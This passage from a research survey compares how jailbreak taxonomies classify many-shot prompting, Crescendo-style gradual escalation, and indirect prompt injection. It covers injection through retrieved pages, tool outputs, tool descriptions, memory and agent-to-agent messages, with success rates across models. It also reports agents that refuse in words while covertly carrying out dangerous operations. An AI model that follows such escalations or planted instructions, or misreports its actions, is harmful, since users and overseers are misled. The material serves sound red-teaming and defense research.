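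Anil and colleagues found similar curves on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, and took this as evidence that the attack uses ordinary in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law for the attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The similarity between the attack and harmless tasks supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because quite different processes can produce power laws. Anil and colleagues derived one from a simple model in which a single component averages information from all the examples. If the attack uses ordinary in-context learning, developers can't easily prevent it without also weakening an ability that users want. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples, so the attack needed fewer.

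### What the mitigations changed

In this formula, a mitigation that raises *C* makes a harmful answer less likely for any given number of examples, but an attacker can compensate by adding more. In the invented case above, if *C* doubles to 20, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach the same probability. Lowering *α* toward zero would stop additional examples from helping the attacker.

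Ordinary safety training raised *C* and left *α* largely unchanged, whether it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. The researchers then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to 10 examples. When they tested the fine-tuned model on prompts with up to 30 examples, *C* was again higher and *α* was nearly the same. Such training could protect a model whose context window is short enough, but each extension of the window weakens the protection.

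Changing the prompt before it reached the model had mixed results. Adding 20 examples of refused questions before a 205-example attack lowered its success rate, the share of questions that got harmful answers, from 61 to 54 percent. Adding a written warning both before and after the attack lowered it to 2 percent. In the paper's main text, these figures are for questions about deception, but in its appendix they are for questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, since the success rate of an undefended 205-example attack was 73 percent for deception and averaged 59 percent across the four categories, which is closer to 61 percent. The researchers did not measure how much the warning would interfere with ordinary use.

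Chen and colleagues later got a similarly large effect from a single refused question when it came last. On Llama 3.1 8B, the undefended attack succeeded on 63.5 percent of HarmBench requests. The rate fell to 58 percent with the refusal at the start of the prompt and to 4.2 percent with the refusal after the final question. In the earlier results too, refusals at the start had little effect and a warning that also appeared at the end had a large one, so position may matter more than the number of safe examples.

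### A new class, or few-shot prompting at a larger scale?

The 2023 category closest to many-shot prompting is the few-shot prompt. Rao and colleagues called it few-shot hacking, and Wei and colleagues included one among the 30 methods they tested. Anil and colleagues credit a different team, Z. Wei, Wang and Wang, with studying the same idea in 2023 as an "in-context attack". *PANDAS* (2025) describes these earlier attacks as usually using 8 to 16 examples, and many-shot prompting as extending them to as many as 256.

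Anthropic called the attack part of "a new class of jailbreaking vulnerabilities", while acknowledging that researchers had already studied short versions. The case for a new class is about defense, since Anil and colleagues argue that existing safety training works against the short version but not the long one, so a developer who treated them as one problem might think it solved.

If attacks are classified by how the prompt is constructed, though, the evidence favors putting few-shot and many-shot prompting in a single class. The prompt has the same form with 8 examples as with 256, and its effect follows one curve across that range, with no break to suggest a new mechanism. Any dividing line would be arbitrary and would differ between behaviors. About 8 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users more than half the time, while requests for help with violence succeeded less than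 40 percent of the time even with 205.

Many-shot prompting therefore partly supports each hypothesis about drift. The timing fits the idea that taxonomies change when systems change, since researchers named the attack soon after context windows became large enough for it. But the taxonomies of 2023 already included planting examples in a prompt, and the longer window changed how well this worked. A codebook could record this by keeping one category for planted examples and noting their number separately.

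Recent taxonomies classify many-shot prompting differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives it its own class, tied to long contexts. Chen and colleagues group it with gradual escalation under "context-based" attacks and describe an attacker who works through multi-turn conversations, although Anil and colleagues sent the whole invented dialogue as one query. Another *SoK*, by Hong, Wu and colleagues, covers 272 studies and puts multi-turn techniques in one branch and the exploitation of in-context learning in another, for attacks on weaknesses in the model itself.

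The survey of agent jailbreaks by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorts attacks of this kind by target, so a many-shot prompt typed by a user belongs with other attacks on the user-agent exchange, whatever its length. Its invented turns look more like fabricated dialogue on Damianakis and Psounis's construction axis. These placements follow from the axis each scheme uses and are little evidence of any change in the attack.

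### Is it the examples or the length?

Kim and colleagues questioned whether the harmful examples matter. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful questions, filling the context with different kinds of text. Harmless question-and-answer pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Even meaningless placeholder text worked. When they fitted different numbers of examples into the same amount of context, success followed context length more closely than the number of examples. Contrary to Anil and colleagues, they found no consistent benefit from varied topics, possibly because Kim's team took examples from public datasets instead of generating new ones.

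These comparisons all used an opening instruction that gave the model a secret role, which is itself a form of jailbreak. When the instruction was safe, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The results may therefore show that long contexts weaken a model's resistance to a role-play attack, rather than that harmless examples teach it to comply with harmful requests.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) states the disagreement more precisely. Later compliance could depend on how many examples show the model complying, on how many of those are harmful, or on both counts, with harmless examples either adding to the effect or diluting it. Kim and colleagues' results are closest to the first possibility. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* supports dilution, because attack success in its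 tests on multimodal models rose with both the number of harmful examples and their share of all examples.

Other studies support Kim and colleagues' broader point that long contexts create problems even without planted examples. The attack in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) surrounds a harmful request with long, harmless text on a related subject. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examines requests whose harmful purpose a model can infer only by combining fragments scattered across up to 64,000 tokens. Neither is many-shot prompting, so a taxonomy that treats "long-context attack" and "many-shot prompting" as synonyms would misclassify both.

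A long context can also make a model less useful to an attacker. *When Refusals Fail* reports that agents lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmful and benign tasks, even though their advertised context windows were much larger. Refusals became more common in some models and less common in others. A falling attack success rate in a very long context may therefore mean that the model can no longer do the task, which would look like better safety on a benchmark that counts only harmful completions.

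### How newer models fare

Plain many-shot prompting has become much less effective against some commercial models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on about 10 percent of harmful requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, it succeeded on 10.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3. It worked more often on the small open models, at 63.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples produced those last two rates, giving 32 in its main table but 64 for Llama and 256 for Qwen in a later test.

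Newer models can still learn from harmful examples, despite the lower rates. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) used a different pattern-completion format against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. None of 50 attempts succeeded without harmful examples, while 94 percent succeeded with five. The two studies used different requests and judged success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a prompt with five harmful examples would have fitted easily in a 2023 context window, so the number of examples is a poor way to define the category.

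Developers may have defended their models better against the familiar long dialogue than against other uses of context. Chen and colleagues also tested Crescendo, a gradual-escalation attack, on the same commercial models. It succeeded on 46 percent of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 57 percent of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the rates were 100 and 88.9 percent.

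## Is gradual escalation over many turns a new class of attack?

Attackers told Inie and colleagues about gradual escalation within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but it became a named class of attack only in April 2024, when Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) proposed Crescendo as a new class of multi-turn jailbreak in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. A Crescendo attack opens with a general question related to the forbidden subject, then moves closer to it by referring back to the model's own replies.

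### Why labels on single prompts miss it

One of their examples had the nearly harmless goal of making Llama 2 70B write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a history of that word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". Someone labeling the third message alone couldn't tell what "it" meant. None of the three messages contains a persona, an encoding, a claim of authority or any other feature that would place it in a 2023 taxonomy.

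Russinovich and colleagues then removed or changed messages and estimated how likely the model was to comply with the last one. To do this, they compared the probability that its reply would start with "Sure" with the probability that it would start with "I", which usually began a refusal.

| Messages sent | Estimated chance of compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
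| History of profanity, then of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, then the paragraph | 17.3% |
| Both histories, then the paragraph | 99.9% |
| Both histories, then the paragraph, with the word named | Under 1% |

The last message is identical in the third and fourth rows. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the model's reply at turn *t* as *r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where *q*ₜ is the new message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier messages and replies. A codebook for single prompts assigns a label from *q*ₜ alone, so it must give both rows the same label, even though the chance of compliance differs by more than 80 percentage points. In the last row, wording that would have revealed the goal to a coder also made the model refuse.

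These figures come from one example and one model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough sign of compliance. But the coding problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The messages form an attack as a sequence, so a coder has to read them in order, along with the replies.

### The Crescendo experiments

The researchers first ran Crescendo by hand on ten forbidden tasks against seven chat services and models, based on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. They allowed up to four attempts per task and usually edited and resent any message that the model refused. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and target, counting two in which the Gemini service produced the material but a separate filter then caught it.

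They also automated the attack by having GPT-4 read each reply and write the next message. After a refusal, the program deleted the refused message from the target's history and tried another, up to ten times. They tested it on 50 AdvBench requests, with ten runs per request and up to ten rounds per run, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The table gives two attack success rates for each model: the average share of runs that succeeded, and the share of requests on which at least one run succeeded.

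| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one run | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot prompting, 100 examples | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The paper's abstract puts Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 at 29 to 61 percent. The gaps in success rate were 16 to 34 percentage points, and dividing them by Crescendo's own success rate gives the abstract's figures. Chain of Attack has only one rate per model because the researchers kept its default procedure, which already ran several attempts in parallel.

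Multi-turn attacks existed before Crescendo. The Contextual Interaction Attack also builds up to its target through a series of questions, all written in advance. Crescendo's contribution was to adapt each message to the model's last reply while keeping openly malicious text out of the attacker's messages.

### How red-teaming projects labeled whole conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues used experienced red-teamers at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services. The red-teamers tried to get four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different added defense, to answer 240 HarmBench requests.

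Each tester had 30 minutes per request and could use any number of turns. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second tried without seeing the first attempt. A third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then checked the attacks that the human reviewers had approved. The testers succeeded on 51.7 to 87.9 percent of requests, depending on the defense. The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks against three of the defenses, and at least one of those attacks succeeded on 8.3 to 68.3 percent of requests.

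The team released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, or about five prompts each, under the name Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. Testers labeled every conversation with one of seven tactics:

- Direct request: asking for the harmful material outright.
- Echoing: asking the model to repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement.
- Hidden intention streamline: a series of turns that look harmless alone but add up to a harmful request.
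- Injection: supplying a particular input to get a particular outcome.
- Obfuscation: burying the harmful content among harmless symbols, synonyms or data.
- Output format: requiring a certain style or layout.
- Request framing: adding a fictional, urgent or emotional context.

Scale AI's staff developed this list over dozens of commercial projects, so it reflects the distinctions that working testers found useful. Only "hidden intention streamline" requires more than one turn. Yet about 92 percent of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one, which means many multi-turn conversations must have labels that would also fit a single prompt. In Li and colleagues' example, a tester gets an accurate explanation of a health risk and then asks the model, in look-alike characters, to reverse it. They label this conversation "obfuscation", although it also depends on the earlier turn.

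This happens because testers must choose one dominant tactic, so they can label a conversation for its turn structure or its wording, but not both. A count of "hidden intention" conversations would therefore understate how often attackers built up to a request.

Outside researchers can't easily relabel the data, either. The success rates imply about 685 successful attacks on HarmBench alone, but the company released only 537 conversations, after removing sensitive and export-controlled material. It also removed every model reply, and because the attack works by referring to those replies, anyone relabeling the conversations would be missing half of the sequence.

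In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) allowed several labels per conversation. They ran a challenge in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The nine tasks ranged from eliciting biased statements to extracting a hidden word from the system prompt. The students produced 1,364 adversarial conversations, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labeled them by hand with a taxonomy they had drawn from earlier work and revised as they studied the attacks.

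Its seven families partly follow the three types that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023.

| Family | Closest type in Liu and colleagues | Conversations | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Pretending | 696 | 15.1% |
| Privilege escalation | Privilege escalation | 100 | 11.0% |
| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | Attention shifting, in part | 289 | 13.1% |
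| Persuasion | None | 250 | 14.4% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | None | 139 | 9.4% |
| Goal conflict | None | 624 | 11.9% |
| Data poisoning | None | 198 | 17.2% |

Giarrusso and colleagues explicitly match the first two families to types in the older scheme. The third resembles attention shifting, but they credit it to a later taxonomy. The other four are additions at this level, although two draw on causes of failure described by Wei and colleagues. Goal conflict draws on competing objectives, and encoding draws on mismatched generalization.

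Some patterns also changed families. Liu's group put "assumed responsibility" under pretending, while the newer taxonomy puts it under goal conflict. The imaginary superior model moved from privilege escalation to a kind of role-play. A family's share in 2023 is therefore not directly comparable with its share in 2025, even where the family has a close counterpart.

Gradual escalation belongs to the data poisoning family, where it is called "incremental poisoning". "Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data, but here it means corrupting the conversation. The family also includes many-shot prompting and planting false facts. In all three, earlier text changes how the model treats the final request.

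When students used incremental poisoning on its own, it succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33 percent), compared with about 14 percent of all conversations. This doesn't establish that escalation works better, because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty and students chose their own techniques. The conversations were also only about three prompts long, which left little room for gradual escalation.

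Some evidence suggests that the categories are hard to apply. The researchers removed the final reply from 91 successful conversations and asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques in each. It recovered an average of 26 percent of the family labels when given the taxonomy, compared with 22 percent without it. A human coder might do much better, but whole conversations with several overlapping labels are clearly hard to classify.

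### Sorting attacks by how they organize intent

In August 2026, Siyuan Li, Wulianghai and colleagues published another *SoK*, on multi-turn jailbreaks. They found 45 attack methods in the literature and sorted them into four kinds by how the attacker organizes a harmful aim over an interaction. A method can belong to several kinds.

| Kind | What the attacker organizes | Methods | What a monitor needs to see |
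|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content of successive messages | About 40 | Usually one whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The plan behind the messages, whether fixed in advance or revised after replies | About 30 | Usually one whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Several related conversations, with results from one guiding the others | 8 | The linked conversations |
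| Session splitting | Pieces of the request, sent in separate conversations and recombined elsewhere | 3 | The linked conversations |

Trajectory branching and session splitting are much less studied than the other two. The survey's experiments leave them out because its authors found no implementation suited to a controlled comparison. Attacks that combine many turns with images or tools are also scarce in this literature. These counts describe published methods, so they don't measure how often real attackers split a request across sessions.

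Labeling conversations instead of prompts makes escalation visible, but not session splitting, where an attacker sends each piece of a request in a separate conversation. Because no single conversation contains the attack, a codebook would have to give one label to a group of conversations, and someone would first need to know that they belong together.

Strategy refinement raises a different difficulty because it describes the attacker's process. A fixed script and an adaptive program could produce identical conversations, even though only the adaptive program refines its strategy. Researchers can tell whether an attack uses strategy refinement from a paper that explains the method, but often not from a saved log.

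Two reviewers agreed on the labels for 40 of the 45 methods before discussing the rest, which is reasonable for a scheme with multiple labels. But the survey's label for Scale AI's human testing, trajectory branching, is puzzling. The survey's rules reserve that label for attacks in which one attempt informs another, and the Scale AI testers who took over a request received no information from earlier attempts. The label would fit only if the coders had in mind a single tester trying several routes.

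The survey requires a real exchange with the model, so it excludes many-shot prompting, which puts invented dialogue in a single prompt. Giarrusso's group put many-shot prompting in the same family as gradual escalation because their taxonomy requires only that earlier text prepare the model for a later request.

### Does a conversation just give the attacker more tries?

Every turn is another chance for the model to give a harmful answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

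*P*(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35 percent for single-turn attacks and 86 percent for attacks of up to five turns, and attributes the gain to steering and adaptation. But five independent attempts, each with a 35 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.65⁵ = 0.88), so the gap alone is not evidence that the conversation mattered.

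Assuming that attempts are independent usually overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed, though, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attempts succeed 70 percent of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 35 percent, but five attempts raise the overall rate only to 50 percent. Russinovich's results show the same effect. Many-shot prompting succeeded in 37 percent of runs against GPT-4. Ten independent runs would have produced at least one success on 99 percent of requests, but the actual figure was 86 percent.

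Those results also weaken Crescendo's lead, which holds when each conversation counts as one attempt but not when each message does. A Crescendo run could involve ten or more messages, while a many-shot run used one long prompt. On GPT-4, ten many-shot prompts produced at least one success on 86 percent of requests, compared with 56.2 percent for an average Crescendo run. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 88 and 82.6 percent.

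Some multi-turn attacks barely use the conversation. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an attack that can run for five turns, but on all four models tested, the median success came on the first. The attacking model's training rewarded early success, so this isn't typical of every method. Still, "multi-turn" in an attack's description may refer only to the number of turns the attack is allowed. A codebook could record the turn on which the first harmful answer appeared, so that coders don't label techniques from later turns that played no part in the success.

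Zhang and colleagues measured how much five multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. They first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges. They then allowed at most ten exchanges, with no more than three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Finally, they counted a success under the smaller budget only if three automated judges agreed. These are the shares of 159 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o:

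| Attack | Original budget | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

More search explains a large part of ActorBreaker's success, but apparently none of Crescendo's. Crescendo's success rate was just as stable on GPT-5, at 24.1 percent with the original budget and 24.8 percent with the limited one. Foot-in-the-Door, named after the persuasion technique of starting with a small request, also held up when the budget shrank, but most of its successes disappeared under the stricter judging. These comparisons don't fully answer the objection, because even the limited budget allows ten exchanges. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, recommend reporting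 results at attempt budgets set in advance.

The multi-turn *SoK* includes a more direct test, in which 100 harmful requests were sent to four models in three ways: once directly, repeatedly with small changes of wording after each refusal, and through Foot-in-the-Door. The last two methods were each limited to ten turns. The final column below is calculated rather than measured, by applying the formula above to the direct success rate with *n* = 10.

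| Model | One direct request | Repeated requests | Gradual escalation | Ten independent direct requests, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repetition helped very little, and the survey concludes that the way the conversation is organized matters, not just the number of queries. However, the repeated requests all came in one conversation, after the model had already refused. The effect of a single refused question on many-shot prompting suggests that earlier refusals may make another more likely. Ten fresh conversations would be a fairer comparison, and if they were independent, they would roughly match or beat escalation on three of the four models. The true figure for fresh attempts probably lies between the second and last columns,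 so this experiment leaves the question open.

Tests that hold the number of attempts constant provide better evidence. The swear-word example does this, because the attacker gets only one try at the final message. Adding the opening question raised the estimated chance that the model would comply with that message from 17.3 to 99.9 percent.

The survey also describes an experiment that varied the preparatory questions, each rated for harmfulness, while keeping the number of turns the same. Against Llama 3, the attack succeeded on 82 percent of 50 final requests when the questions became steadily more harmful, 48 percent when they came in random order, and 46 percent when they were all mild. The number of tries alone would not explain that difference.

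The effect was less general than the survey's text implies. Random order worked just as well on Mistral, and mild questions worked just as well on two Vicuna models. On Gemma 2 9B, the difference between rising and random order was three requests out of 50. Escalation therefore seems to have its own effect on some models, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Extra attempts probably explain much of the advantage that papers report for multi-turn attacks.

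### Does the attack need separate turns?

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined how conversation history affects a model's internal activity. They used Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts this activity when the model begins to produce harmful text. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against the defended version in 54.2 percent of attempts. The defense's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8 percent for single-turn attacks not used in training.

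The researchers trained classifiers to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's internal activations. The classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate on single exchanges. The researchers then took the final harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and fed each back to the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. With more turns restored, the classifiers generally labeled less of the same answer as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the sharpest drop came from restoring just one earlier turn.

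This fits the idea that a harmless-looking history changes how the model interprets its own answer. But the classifiers were trained only on single exchanges, so part of the drop could be due to the lack of long conversations in their training data. The study also covers only five attacks on one family of models.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation history into a single user message, the classifiers' results hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. Ha, Kim and colleagues likewise found in *M2S* that multi-turn jailbreaks could still work when converted into single structured prompts. The content that builds up before the final request therefore seems to matter more than its division into turns.

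These findings support treating the number of turns as part of delivery, as Damianakis and Psounis do. But they don't show that gradual escalation is the same as an ordinary single prompt. The flattened version in Bullwinkel's study included replies that the model had written during the original conversation. An attacker starting with one message would have to write those replies, which the researchers consider impractical. A codebook could have one field for whether the content escalates and another for whether it arrives in one message or several. Coders could then give a conversation and its flattened copy the same construction label but different delivery labels.

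This category's history fits poorly with the idea that taxonomies follow new features. The Crescendo paper named this class of attack more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Multi-turn chat had been available all along, but researchers had since begun to generate and collect whole conversations to study.

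## How did indirect injection and attacks through tools enter the taxonomies?

Indirect prompt injection was public before most jailbreak taxonomies existed. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described how an attacker can plant instructions in a web page, email or document that a model will later read. Liu and colleagues' taxonomy of ChatGPT jailbreaks, which appeared in May, had no category for this, probably because it covered only prompts written for users to type into ChatGPT, all of which were direct. By October, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* had a separate heading for indirect injection.

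### The first taxonomy of indirect injection

Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks on three axes.

| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Threat | Information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content, loss of availability |
| Injection method | Passive (waiting for the model to retrieve the text), active (sending it, for instance by email), user-driven (tricking a person into pasting it), hidden (encoding it or fetching it in stages) |
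| Target | People in general, particular people or groups, automated systems, the service itself |

They adapted the threats from existing taxonomies of cyberattacks. They sorted by threat instead of technique so that the scheme would still apply when techniques and models changed. However, the injection methods overlap. An email with encoded instructions is both active and hidden, so a coder who had to pick one method would need another rule.

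To test the threats, they built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools for searching the web, handling email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. In one test, an email made the model forward the same instructions to other people, spreading the prompt like a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from those notes, which reactivated the attack. A third attack made the model fetch new instructions from a server that stood in for the attacker's.

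Greshake and colleagues had designed the application before Bing Chat and ChatGPT plugins launched, as a guess at what future products would do. Some of these tests in the revised paper used GPT-4, so the results may be slightly later than the February version. Even so, worms and poisoned memory were in a taxonomy well before anyone is known to have tried them on a widely used assistant. This doesn't fit the prediction that a category appears only after the feature it depends on is in use. They could name the threats early because they borrowed them from computer security and built the missing features themselves.

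They also attacked live products. At the time, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but the jailbreak worked when it reached the model indirectly. Delivery therefore affected whether the attack worked, as well as how an annotator would label it. The attacks were weaker on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Instructions planted in an imported package could influence its suggestions, but they became much less effective inside larger programs.

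### When the attacker isn't the user

In a chatbot jailbreak, the attacker types the prompt and receives the harmful text. With indirect injection, the user becomes the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats this reversal as a change in the threat model. One poisoned page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it, so an attacker can reach more people without doing more work.

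The attack also depends on which text the model should obey. Damianakis and Psounis, in *SoK*, summarize several companies' documents as a ranking of channels by authority, though this ranking is not an agreed standard. The developer's prompt ranks high and the user's message ranks in the middle. Retrieved documents, tool outputs, uploaded files, messages from other agents and memories the system extracted itself have no authority. An indirect injection succeeds when text from a channel with no authority overrides a higher-ranked instruction.

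When a model can use tools, an attack may cause harm through the model's actions. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, where they build a taxonomy from 932 research papers. They classify an attack's target as safety bypass if the attack succeeds through harmful output, such as a chatbot's explanation of a crime. If the attack requires the model to act, like the email that gets an assistant to forward meeting notes, they classify the target as system hijacking.

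Iyer and colleagues put 45 of their 49 categories of indirect injection under system hijacking and the other four under service disruption, which includes triggering costly tool calls. They put none under safety bypass because, they say, indirect injection works mainly when a model has tools. But that leaves no category for a harmful request hidden in a document that an assistant is about to summarize, where the harm is in the text the assistant writes. Greshake and colleagues had also made Bing Chat produce harmful outputs, including false summaries and politically slanted answers. The clean split between output and action therefore comes partly from how Iyer and colleagues drew up their categories.

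Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, make a similar distinction between content jailbreaks, which they judge by the model's text, and behavior jailbreaks, which they judge by changes to the computer. They gave agents dangerous instructions on a real operating system, compared the system before and after, and restored it between tests. Separate judges assessed what the agent said and what had happened, which gives four possible results:

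| | Operation carried out | Operation not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies in words | Complete jailbreak | Attack deception |
| Agent refuses in words | Covert execution | Complete failure of the attack |

Someone who read only the agent's reply would record covert execution as a safe refusal, so the paper's attack success rate counts every test in which the operation took place, whatever the agent said. By that measure, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 40.64 percent of the high-risk operations.

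An agent can also produce harmful content and take unsafe actions in the same run. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which compares the risk labels of several agent benchmarks, notes this overlap and places fraud and credential abuse under both categories. Labeling such a run as only one or the other loses information. Separate yes-or-no fields for harmful content and unsafe action would avoid this.

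### Five channels into an agent

Most later categories are named after the channel that carries the attacker's text. The table gives an early example of each, mainly from the 36 studies and incidents that Brodt and colleagues collected for February 2023 to January 2026.

| Channel | System feature | Early examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Web search and document retrieval | Bing Chat, February 2023 |
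| Tool outputs | Models that call tools and read the results | Mock email application, 2023; email assistants, March 2024 |
| Tool descriptions | Tools supplied by outside parties | Hostile tool server, April 2025 |
| Persistent memory | Notes kept between sessions | Mock notes, 2023; ChatGPT, September 2024 |
| Messages between agents | Several models working together | Multi-agent system, October 2024 |

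Retrieval spread first, and Greshake and colleagues list Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Copilot assistants and many ChatGPT plugins as products that companies launched or announced within a few months of ChatGPT. A model that searches the web reads pages written by strangers, so indirect injection became possible as soon as these products launched.

Tool outputs are hard to separate from retrieved documents, because an email can count as either. The difference is that an agent uses the result of one tool call to choose the next, so injected text can redirect a series of actions. Plugins already gave models tools in 2023, but the first attack in Brodt and colleagues' list on an agent that operates a computer dates from October 2024. Seven of the list's 21 cases from 2025 onward involve AI coding assistants.

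A model decides which tool to use partly by reading the tools' descriptions. Developers used to write these descriptions, and Damianakis and Psounis give such text the same authority as the developer's prompt. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, a description may now come from a stranger, and the standard treats it as untrusted by default. Two identically worded descriptions could therefore have different authority depending on who wrote them. Skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out a kind of task, create a similar problem. LITMUS tests malicious skill files, and Brodt and colleagues include a January 2026 attack that used one to steal files from Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork.

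With memory, an attacker can plant instructions that take effect later. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways for such instructions to persist. They can stay in a stored email or document until someone's question leads the system to retrieve it, or they can enter the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation. The September 2024 attack on ChatGPT used a web page to put instructions into long-term memory. In an attack called MINJA, the attacker plants the memory through ordinary queries, without an outside page. The attack's text arrives directly in one session and from stored data in another, so a codebook that allows only one delivery label per attack can't describe it fully. By July 2026 this area had its own taxonomy, *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026).

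Messages between agents can carry injections when one model's output is another's input. Morris II, the March 2024 attack on email assistants, spread by copying itself into outgoing messages, much as the mock worm had done a year earlier. In October 2024, Prompt Infection spread between agents inside a single system.

These are the dates of attacks, not product launches, so they are weak evidence about how quickly categories follow features. For example, an attack on ChatGPT's memory shows that the feature existed by September 2024, but not how long attackers took to exploit it. The dates do show that the channels did not open in order from simple to complex, since attacks that spread between agents came before the first case here of a hostile tool server.

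### A taxonomy of agent jailbreaks, mostly filled with chatbot attacks

In September 2026, Mia and colleagues published the systematization of agent jailbreaks mentioned earlier. They searched for work available from 2022 to August 2026 and found 271 candidate studies or methods for attacks and 88 for defenses. After screening, they kept 116 attacks and 63 defenses.

They record an attack's entry route and its goal separately. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy of the model or agent and causes a prohibited output, reasoning step, stored memory or action. An injection that only redirects a permitted task is out of scope. By this rule, the meeting-notes email is a jailbreak only if the agent has a policy against sending private notes outside the company, even though the email would have the same effect without one.

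The rule extends "jailbreak" beyond harmful text but keeps it narrower than "prompt injection". They don't apply it consistently, though. Their list includes the HackAPrompt competition, even though they note that it mainly concerned prompt injection and not harmful jailbreaks.

For attackers without access to a model's internals, the taxonomy has five headings: the exchange with the user, planning and reasoning, tools, memory, and communication between agents. Going by the surface listed for each attack, only two of the 116 attacks target tools, one targets memory and six target communication between agents. One of the two under tools, AgentHarm, is a benchmark rather than an attack. One of the six under communication between agents, PRP, attacks a model protected by a second model that checks its answers, a setup very different from a team of agents.

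Most of the 116 attacks were designed for conversational models, even though the five headings they are listed under describe agents. This is partly because the scope rule excludes injections that merely redirect an agent. The headings therefore don't represent five well-populated classes of attack.

The systematization also includes experiments on an agent with tools, retrieval and memory. The results below are for runs in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answers. TRACE is an attack on planning, and Self-Eval is a defense.

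| Condition | Requests with a harmful final answer | Unsafe plans | Unsafe memory |
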